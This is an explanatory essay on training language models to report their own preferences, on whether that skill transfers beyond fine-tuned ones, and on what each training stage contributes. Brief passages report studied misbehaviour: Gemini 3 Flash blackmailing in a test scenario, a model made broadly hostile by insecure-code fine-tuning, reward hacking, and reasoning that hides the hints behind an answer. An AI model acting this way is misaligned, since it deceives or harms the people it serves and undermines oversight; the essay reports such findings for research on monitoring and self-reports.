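# Training language models to report preferences that fine-tuning did not instill

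## Why training a model on self-reports is useful only if it transfers

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of examples. The resulting model is hard to interpret, so developers can see what it answers without knowing why. Some researchers try to learn why from the model itself. They train it to produce self-reports, which are statements about what drives its choices, and compare those statements with its behavior.

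How useful this is depends partly on where a model's preferences come from, and therefore on how developers train it. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a massive general collection and acquires most of its abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the responses it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and an algorithm makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

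*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the full training recipe for a family of six open models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in "mid-training", which continues the same prediction task on more carefully chosen text. For post-training, the developers ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies, each in its own domain, then merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. Two of the smaller models then went through a brief extra stage on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The order of post-training stages varies between developers.

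Experiments on self-reports usually take a finished model and add a round of fine-tuning that is tiny compared with the model's earlier training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 example choices each. An instilled preference is one that experimenters put into a model through this added fine-tuning. A native preference also guides the model's choices, but it comes from pretraining or the developer's own post-training.

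### What self-reports are for

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. A doctor would want to know what led to that conclusion. If the model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even against the clinical evidence, an accurate self-report would include the fact that the user's suggestion had influenced the diagnosis.

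Many models already write out reasoning before they answer, but this text is an unreliable guide to what influenced them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews evidence that when a biasing feature of the prompt sways a model's answer, the model justifies the answer without mentioning that feature. In one study, reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Researchers can also study a model without relying on its own account, either by varying the inputs and observing the outputs or by working out what the network's components do. According to Li, the second approach requires painstaking manual analysis that is difficult to scale to the most capable models.

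Plunkett and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to ask the model, as people most often do with each other. They hope that trained self-reports could reveal dangerous motives, such as power-seeking, or tell users when an answer rests on faulty or biased information. Self-reports matter most where outside checks are weakest. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) lists such cases, including outputs too long or complicated for a person to follow, behaviors too rare to observe reliably, and claims about purely internal reasoning.

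### The problem of correct answers

Self-report training is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so every example needs a prompt and a correct response, or label. A person can work out the label for an arithmetic problem, but the label for a question such as "how heavily did you weigh the price?" is a fact about the model that somebody has to know in order to write the example.

Ordinary human feedback does not establish whether a model's self-reports are true. As *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains, annotators choose between two finished responses, and training moves the model toward the type they prefer. The whole process works on text, so if a model wrongly denied having some internal state and annotators liked the denial, training would reinforce it exactly as it would a true one. Researchers have a similar problem because, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, the true causes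 of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

The easiest way around the problem is to create the fact oneself. Plunkett and colleagues did this with attribute weights, numbers that say how strongly, and in which direction, each feature of an option affects a choice. They invented 100 decision-makers, among them Macbeth shopping for a condo, and for each one drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. If ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights and o₁ to o₅ are an option's features, rescaled to a common range, the option's score is

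ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

and the decision-maker picks whichever of two options scores higher. Take a simplified case with two features. Suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −30. A condo that rates 0.9 on height and 0.8 on area scores 72 − 24 = 48. One that rates 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 3 = 29, so Macbeth takes the first. The researchers fine-tuned the models on choices like this without ever showing them the weights. Afterwards they had a ready label for the question of how Macbeth weighs ceiling height: +80.

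Because the preferences are drawn at random, a model cannot work them all out from general knowledge. It could guess that Macbeth likes high ceilings, since most people do, but not that he was assigned a dislike of large condos.

The same idea works for states other than preferences. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) showed a small model ten sentences, added an artificial signal to the model's internal activity at one of them, and trained the model to say which one. The researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen where to put the signal.

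### The argument

Labels obtained in this way have an obvious weakness, which can be set out in steps.

1. Self-report training needs correct answers, and the easiest way to have them is to instill the process that the model will report.
2. Many of the processes that people want a model to report did not come from such fine-tuning.
3. Where experimenters did instill the process, they already know what a correct report contains, so the report tells them nothing new.
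4. Training that improves reports of instilled processes, and no others, therefore has little practical use.
5. The value of the training depends on transfer, that is, on improvement in cases of a kind that the training did not contain.

Before their third and last experiment, Plunkett and colleagues had shown that training improved reports of instilled weights. In introducing that experiment, they write that the training would have "limited utility" if it improved only those reports, because many of the internal processes people want to know about don't come from fine-tuning. Step 3 gives a reason they don't state.

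Step 2 is a factual claim about what fine-tuning does to a model, and it needs its own evidence. It also needs careful reading, because developers fine-tune their models too. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests knows what the reward was, but not necessarily which habits the model learned as a result. Li lists reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the trainers did not intend) and reliance on misleading cues among the unintended effects of training that self-reports should capture. These can arise in post-training, yet nobody has a label for them. The argument depends on whether somebody chose the process and kept a record of it.

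Step 3 has an exception when the person asking about a preference is not the one who instilled it, for example when an auditor receives a model that another company has fine-tuned. Even a narrow skill at reporting instilled preferences could help the auditor, though this use is minor compared with the hopes described above.

Step 1 is the most open to challenge, because researchers can also get labels by measuring native behavior. In an early example, *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their own response to a prompt, such as whether it would be an even number, and got the label by running the model on that prompt. More recent work measures the causes of a behavior. An automated system edits a real user's prompt, samples new responses, and records how often the behavior still appears. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*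 (2026) describes a training set of 4,520 questions built from such measurements.

Plunkett and colleagues could have trained the models directly on reports of their native preferences. To test such reports, they had to estimate the native weights from the models' choices, and they could have used those estimates as training labels. For attribute weights, then, transfer from instilled preferences is convenient but not really necessary.

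But measurement also has limits. Li points out that training a model to explain itself may change its behavior, which could make labels measured beforehand incorrect. Researchers also can only measure what they can observe, which excludes many of the cases where a self-report would be most valuable. Measured labels make the training examples more similar to the cases of interest, but the training still has to transfer to those cases.

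### Perez and Long's proposal

The plan to train models on self-reports that people can check, and rely on transfer to those they cannot, goes back to *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023), which expanded on a short 2022 blog post by Perez. Perez and Long wanted evidence on whether AI systems have morally significant states, such as pain or desire. They gave existing self-reports almost no weight, because a model trained on many human statements of pain can repeat them, and human raters may reward or discourage such statements for reasons unrelated to their truth.

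As a remedy, Perez and Long proposed training a model on many questions about itself that have known answers. Some are easy to check, such as whether the model accepts images, how accurately it answers questions on a topic, or whether it wrote a given passage. Others concern internal processes, such as whether the model looked for wheels when deciding if a picture showed a car. Perez and Long concede that these answers are harder to obtain and would require better tools for examining networks. They were encouraged by earlier work in which Lin and colleagues trained models to state in words how likely their answers were to be correct.

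Nobody can check a report of desire, so Perez and Long suggested an indirect test. Researchers would withhold whole categories of checkable questions from training, then see whether the model answered them correctly. In their illustration, researchers train the model on questions about uncertainty and task performance, test it on questions about internal representations and influences on an answer, and only then ask about desires. Success is stronger evidence of transfer when the withheld categories differ more from the trained ones. Perez and Long said they were not confident that self-reports could become reliable enough to be informative, and that the plan could fail if, for example, training generalized poorly across kinds of question.

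Plunkett and colleagues describe their study as a step towards this proposal. They used a single type of question instead of a broad mixture, which gave them exact labels but a much narrower base to generalize from.

### How far the training has to carry

"Transfer" can refer to quite different achievements. The table sets out three, using attribute weights as the trained task.

| Transfer to | Training contains | Test contains |
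|---|---|---|
| Other instilled preferences | Correct reports for some of the invented decision-makers | Reports for other decision-makers whose preferences also came from fine-tuning |
| Native preferences of the same form | Correct reports of instilled weights | Reports of weights that the model already used in choices no experimenter trained |
| Different kinds of process | Correct reports of attribute weights | Reports of something other than a weighted comparison, such as whether a user's suggestion swayed a diagnosis |

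Success with other instilled preferences shows that the model did more than memorize the answers it was trained on. But it doesn't answer the argument above, because the experimenters still know every weight in advance.

Plunkett and colleagues report that training clearly improved models' self-reports of native preferences, which fine-tuning did not instill, when these had the same form as the instilled ones. This begins to answer whether the training transfers. But the native preferences they tested were modest, such as a model's assumptions about which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and the format of the question and answer stayed the same throughout.

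The larger hopes depend on transfer to different kinds of process, which Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Binder and colleagues tried something similar with self-prediction. Their trained models improved on new sets of prompts when the questions asked about familiar properties, but did no better on related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Li lists transfer across tasks as an open problem and calls it critical, because correct answers to some questions may be prohibitively expensive or impossible to collect.

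### Accuracy, privileged access and grounding

Even clear transfer does not show what has improved. Researchers ask at least three questions about a self-report, and the evidence can be strong on one and weak on another.

The simplest property of a self-report is accuracy, or whether it matches the model's behavior. Atkinson and colleagues call this faithfulness and measure it as the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights estimated from its choices. A high correlation is useful regardless of what produced it.

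Researchers also test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, which they call privileged access. Binder and colleagues train two models on the same facts about the first one. If the first then predicts its own behavior better than the second does, it must be drawing on something beyond those facts. In one comparison, Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Other tests have had different results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model that had just written a sentence judged the temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence.

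A self-report is grounded if it depends causally on the process it describes, so that a different process would have led to a different report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it that phrase, without inspecting its own architecture. Atkinson and colleagues stress that a match between report and behavior cannot show whether the report is grounded. Researchers have to intervene inside the model and see whether the report changes.

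Privileged access does not guarantee that a model's self-reports are grounded in the process of interest either. Plunkett and colleagues observe that a model could pass Binder's test by silently computing its answer and then reading off the property in question. It could report what it was about to choose and might still have no information about why. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have instilled the preference weights and, as a side effect, a separate disposition to state those weights correctly. They say that they did not test whether their models introspect.

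This difference matters when nobody can check the reports. If a model's reports are accurate only because its preferences resemble most people's, they will be wrong when its preferences are unusual, which is when a developer would most want to know about them. A report that depends on the preference itself is more likely to stay accurate in that case.

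## What fine-tuning adds to a model and what was already there

Plunkett and colleagues do not test the claim that many of the processes people want a model to report did not come from fine-tuning. The claim is plainly true if "fine-tuning" means only the small round of training that experimenters add at the end, since GPT-4o was already making choices before experimenters trained it to choose between condos as Macbeth. If the term also covers the developer's own supervised fine-tuning, the claim needs evidence.

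Most of the evidence concerns knowledge and abilities rather than preferences. Comparing two condos requires an ability, while giving the ceilings more weight than the floor area reflects a preference. Pretraining could supply nearly all of a model's abilities, and later training could still determine how the model uses them.

### Early evidence that fine-tuning changes little

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses, most of them from online forums and how-to guides, and used no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters found the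 model's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The raters also tended to prefer it to the response of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

This shows that a pretrained model needs little data to become a usable assistant. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds nothing new, because Plunkett also needed only a few thousand examples to instill random preferences that GPT-4o could not have had before.

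In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a fine-tuned model with its base model, the version that had only been through pretraining. They had the fine-tuned model answer 1,000 prompts and, at each point in an answer, gave the base model the same preceding text. The base model ranked the fine-tuned model's next token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were largely matters of style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "Remember". Lin and colleagues also showed that some base models could perform about as well as fine-tuned ones, without further training, when given three example conversations and a set of written instructions.

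An average over tokens can hide a change in preferences. When a model picks one of two condos, its choice may depend on a single token. A switch from "Sure" to "cannot" also counts as one shifted token, but it turns an answer into a refusal. If post-training changed a model's choices but not its prose, the average would barely change.

Two other early studies looked inside the network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*'s. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared one more time than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

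When Jain and colleagues deleted just 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, its original skill returned and its new one declined. They concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around an ability that was still there. Similarly, after fine-tuning had taught story-writing models to avoid plot twists, a little more training brought the twists back much faster than a model with no earlier exposure could learn them. In the counting task, however, a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step) could change the underlying computation, provided the data offered no shortcut.

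A thin wrapper can matter a great deal for self-reports, though. If someone asks the counting model how it got its number of *b*'s, a correct answer has to mention adding one, which the model learned to do in fine-tuning.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama-7B, on a simple memory task. The prompt lists which object is in each of seven boxes, and the model has to name the contents of one. They traced this ability to a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, switching off the contribution of every other head.

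| Version of Llama-7B | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit accounts for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, so fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism that already existed. But it also brought additional heads into the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the models fine-tuned on arithmetic again from scratch, they found circuits of about 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones.

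### Measuring how much fine-tuning adds

The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. Suppose that θ stands for a model's weights, T for a task and δ for a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is then

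C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

A program here includes everything needed to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or added weights. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model available, many tasks need only a short program when they would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models they tested reached 30%. The pretrained version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made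 little difference. The model could already be adapted to perform well after pretraining, but post-training greatly shortened the program needed. Part of this reduction may come from practice, since the post-training data of both model families included training examples for the benchmark.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use their definition to answer critics who had objected that a few examples seldom bring a model to its best possible score. They reply that the hypothesis should always come with a target score, because the last few points may require far more information than the rest.

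*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower definition of "superficial", limited to what a model can gain from changes to its final output layer, and finds more mixed results. Such changes account for much of the effect of post-training on safety and toxicity, but not for all of its effects, particularly in reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to confine "superficial" to the last layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews further work supporting the hypothesis, including evidence that supervised fine-tuning changes how confidently a model answers but not where it stores facts.

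Later work has largely confirmed the early picture for abilities and made it more precise. This doesn't show that preferences also come from pretraining, because a preference can take up very little information. The five weights for each of Plunkett's 100 decision-makers, rounded to whole numbers, would together fit into about 3,800 bits. That is less than the program that taught OLMo 3 to do school mathematics, yet the weights were all new to the model that learned them. So the small size of a change doesn't show whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or instilled a new preference.

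### Where preferences and values come from

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran one of the few experiments that separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. For example, a model shows a framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, repeating every combination three times with different random seeds. Then they scored each model on 32 biases and checked which models had similar scores.

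Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping separates models, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

The grouping is real but loose, and the two main models also differ in their architecture. Some of the biases hardly showed before fine-tuning, such as the tendency to judge a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score for this bias went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the models kept the direction of their own family. Pretraining seems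 to have determined the direction of each model's bias and fine-tuning seems to have made it visible, so it is hard to attribute a bias like this to one stage alone.

The evidence suggests that the opinions a model expresses come from supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families at regular intervals during post-training. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

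The models' stances shifted early in supervised fine-tuning, in a direction that depended on the data. WildChat contains real conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to stay neutral. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made it more supportive of immigration. Further training on preferred and rejected answers changed little, because the two answers in a typical pair expressed much the same stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers took different stances, some training methods shifted the models' stances considerably.

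This counts against the view that values generally predate supervised fine-tuning, but it supports the argument for transfer in another way. People assembled WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. Fine-tuning can therefore give a model a stance that nobody chose or wrote down.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models, which had gone through every stage of training. The two versions behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat at a programming task and a sample of real user prompts. Reinforcement learning had apparently added little to these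 behaviors. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families, and the comparison doesn't show how much supervised fine-tuning and pretraining each contributed.

A follow-up by the Google DeepMind team tried to find the source of three odd traits in Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared when another Gemini model had written the responses, but largely disappeared when the responses came from OLMo's original data. For the distress, the choice of prompts and the pretrained model seemed to matter more than the source of the responses.

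Traits of a single model can thus have different origins, and it can be hard to tell which stage a trait comes from. Developers often use one model to write the fine-tuning examples for the next, so a habit that reinforcement learning created in the first can reach the second through supervised fine-tuning. Even developers with full access to the training data may be unable to say what a model learned from it. When the Google DeepMind team deleted the prompts that seemed responsible for the two traits, it had almost no effect, but replacing the responses to those prompts with another model's removed the traits.

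### Coherent preferences and a favorite number

Evidence on native preferences in the narrower sense, meaning what a model picks when it has to choose, is less informative about training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, meaning that one set of values could explain more of their choices. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

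Critics doubt that forced choices reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. A forced choice also produces an answer when the model prefers neither option. Even if preferences become more coherent as models get larger, this doesn't show where they come from, because larger models learn more in pretraining but developers also tend to put more work into their post-training.

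Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied a much simpler preference, the number a model picks when asked for one between 1 and 30. All thirty answers are correct, yet Qwen3-4B put 79% of its probability on 17. The larger Qwen3-8B was split between 15 and 17.

Huang and Liu found a single neuron that strongly influences this choice. Qwen3-4B gave 17 in 2% of its replies to a set of newly worded prompts with the range extended to 40. When they set the neuron to zero, the figure rose to 77%. Setting any of 100 randomly chosen neurons to zero had almost no effect.

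This shows where researchers can control the preference, but not which stage of training produced it, and Huang and Liu say its origin remains open. They cite earlier comparisons in which instruction tuning changed models' number choices without making the models favor the same number. To find the origin, researchers would need the same measurements on copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which few developers release.

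### An ability that appeared after supervised fine-tuning

The developers of OLMo release saved copies of their models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) used the copies of OLMo-3.1-32B to study an ability closely related to self-reports. They used Lindsey's test of whether a model can tell that researchers have tampered with its internal activity. To represent a concept such as bread, the researchers record the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activity on similar prompts about unrelated words. They add the difference to the model's activity during a new conversation, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought.

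The detection rate minus the false alarm rate measures how well a model notices injected thoughts, since a model that always says yes would detect every one. The base version of OLMo raised many false alarms and could not tell whether a thought had been injected. After supervised fine-tuning, the model claimed to notice a thought more often when there was none than when there was one, a difference of −11.5 percentage points. The ability appeared only at the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which brought false alarms to about zero and the difference to +9.8 points.

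DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ the probability that it assigned before this stage, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log (π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log (π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, only makes a given answer more likely and has nothing to compare it with.

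Macar and colleagues tested whether this contrast was responsible by training the supervised version of OLMo with a series of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original model fixed. They trained every adapter on the same 5,000 pairs but used the pairs differently each time.

| Training added to the supervised version | Detection rate minus false alarms (percentage points) |
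|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

Every method that contrasted good answers with bad ones produced the ability, but supervised fine-tuning on the same good answers did not. The subject of the answer pairs hardly mattered. Training on multilingual examples alone worked as well as training on the full mixture, and training on mathematics alone also had some effect. The developers had not intended to teach the model about its internal states.

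The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is strongest in OLMo. The official DPO version detected and correctly named the injected concept in only 3.5% of trials with an injection. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the base version of Google's Gemma 3, the best setting reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model, so something else in Google's post-training must also matter. Post-training can also hide the ability. After the researchers removed the internal signal behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

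In the OLMo comparison, the ability arose during post-training, but after supervised fine-tuning. Ruling out supervised fine-tuning as the source therefore does not rule out post-training, and anyone who looked only at the base and supervised versions would be wrong to credit pretraining. GPT-4o's native preferences also cannot be assumed to come from pretraining, because they could have come from any stage of OpenAI's own training.

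Detecting a tampered signal is an ability, and a model's preferences may develop differently. Still, the result is a clear case of training changing what a model can report about itself as a side effect of teaching it something else.

### How far the effects of fine-tuning spread

Fine-tuning can also produce behavior unlike the behavior in its examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should rule over humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something broader from the original examples than how to write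 insecure code.

The Google DeepMind team saw a smaller version of this. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on OLMo's data but substituted Gemini's responses to 89 of the 10,000 prompts. All 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and in each case one of the two sources had refused to answer. The model blackmailed more often in the test scenario after this change.

Other training generalizes less than its designers would like. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared ways of reducing misbehavior in older Claude models. Training directly on scenarios similar to a test improved the score on that test but not results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas generalized better, and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Even so, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*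 (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts.

Together, these results rule out the strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis as an account of behavior. Fine-tuning may add little to a model's knowledge and still change its behavior across many subjects.

Deliberately instilled preferences may leave a trace in a model's internal activity that native preferences lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The fine-tuned models' internal activity differs in a consistent way even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding this difference to a model's activity makes it write text similar to the fine-tuning data. A preference instilled through thousands of near-identical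 examples may leave an equally strong trace. If models learn to report instilled preferences by relying on this trace, they might fail to report native preferences that lack it.

### The premise that survives

The argument for transfer can rest on a weaker premise than the claim that fine-tuning is shallow. It needs only the premise that training gives models many preferences and habits that nobody chose to instill, and for which nobody has a record of what a correct report would be. These can come from pretraining, as the biases in Itzhak's study partly did, or from supervised fine-tuning, as the political stances in Bhatia's study did. Macar's result shows that abilities can also arise unplanned during preference training.

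The stage of training could still affect how well self-report training transfers. A native preference that came from a developer's supervised fine-tuning may resemble an instilled one inside the network, because similar training produced both. One that formed gradually over trillions of tokens of pretraining may work differently. Plunkett and colleagues could not tell which kind they were testing, so success on GPT-4o's native preferences does not guarantee success on preferences from pretraining.

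## Models taught random preferences can partly report them

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), a separate paper from their work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can report an instilled preference, at least when the preference is a broad tendency. Researchers needed to know this before they could test whether self-report training transfers.

The researchers fine-tuned some models to be risk-seeking and others to be cautious, using only examples of choices. A risk-seeking model might learn to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The examples never described the tendency. Yet in an example that Lindsey quotes, when the researchers asked such a model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it could answer "Risk-seeking".

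Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B to see how small a change to the model would produce the effect. They used the smallest possible kind of LoRA adapter, of rank 1, on a single layer. If W is the layer's original weight matrix and x its input, the layer's new output is

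Wx + c(a · x)b

where a and b are two lists of numbers that the training adjusts and c is a fixed scaling factor. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only push the layer's output along one direction, b, by a larger or smaller amount. That was enough. All of the model's answers to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety matched its training, and a much larger adapter on every layer could do no better.

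A change this small might simply be a general push towards risk, which favors the risky gamble in one prompt and the word "risk" in another. The model would then describe itself correctly without using any information about how it chooses.

Plunkett and colleagues built on Betley's method but asked for much more detail. Their models had to report 500 numbers, five for each of 100 characters. A shift in one direction could hardly produce them all.

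### Instilling the preferences

Each character makes one type of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the characters, the products and the five features of each product. The researchers lightly edited these, then drew random weights for each character, which they call target weights.

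In a training example, the model has to imagine that it is Jason Bourne and choose between two vacuum systems. One might have 597 air watts of suction and make 68 decibels of noise, while the other has 926 air watts and makes 65 decibels. The correct response is a single letter, A or B. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each trained on 50 such choices per character and went through the whole set three times.

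Air watts and decibels have different units, so the researchers first rescale each feature:

rescaled value = (value − lowest possible value) / (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

For example, if suction could range from 400 to 1,000 air watts, a system with 700 would get 0.5. The choice then depends on the weighted sum, as it did for Macbeth's condos. Suppose Bourne's weights are 80, −40, 20, 0 and −60.

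| Feature | Weight | Value for A | Value for B | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | +80 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +40 | +24 |
| Noise level | −40 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −8 | −24 |
| Dirt capacity | +20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +18 | +10 |
| Hose reach | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtration efficiency | −60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −18 | −6 |
| **Total** | | | | **32** | **4** |

Bourne therefore chooses A.

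### Estimating what the models learned

Fine-tuning a model toward a set of weights doesn't guarantee that it will use them. The researchers tested which weights the models had learned by giving them 50 new decisions for each character. Each decision had its own context window (the text that a model can see when it answers), so no choice could influence another.

They estimated the learned weights with logistic regression, a standard method for working out what drives a yes-or-no outcome. For each feature, let d be A's rescaled value minus B's. The regression assumes that

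probability of choosing A = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅)

where σ again turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It then looks for the weights w₁ to w₅ that best account for the model's choices. If a model playing Bourne keeps taking the system with more suction, even when the other system is better in most other ways, suction gets a large positive weight.

The method needs many choices because a single choice reveals little about the weights. In the example above, Bourne would also pick A if his weight for filtration were +60 instead of −60. Pairs in which the features favor different options narrow the weights down.

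However, no number of choices can reveal the overall size of the weights. If Bourne doubled all five, both totals would double and he would still choose the same system every time. The models learned from his choices, so they could pick up how his weights compare with each other but not that the first is 80 rather than 40. In the regression, larger weights always fit a perfectly consistent chooser a little better, so the estimates would grow forever. The researchers prevented this by adding a mild assumption that the weights are close to zero.

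This limit affects the results only slightly. Plunkett and colleagues compared weights using a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no such relationship. If a model got every character's ratios right but gave all the characters weights of the same overall size, its weights would still correlate with the targets at about 0.98.

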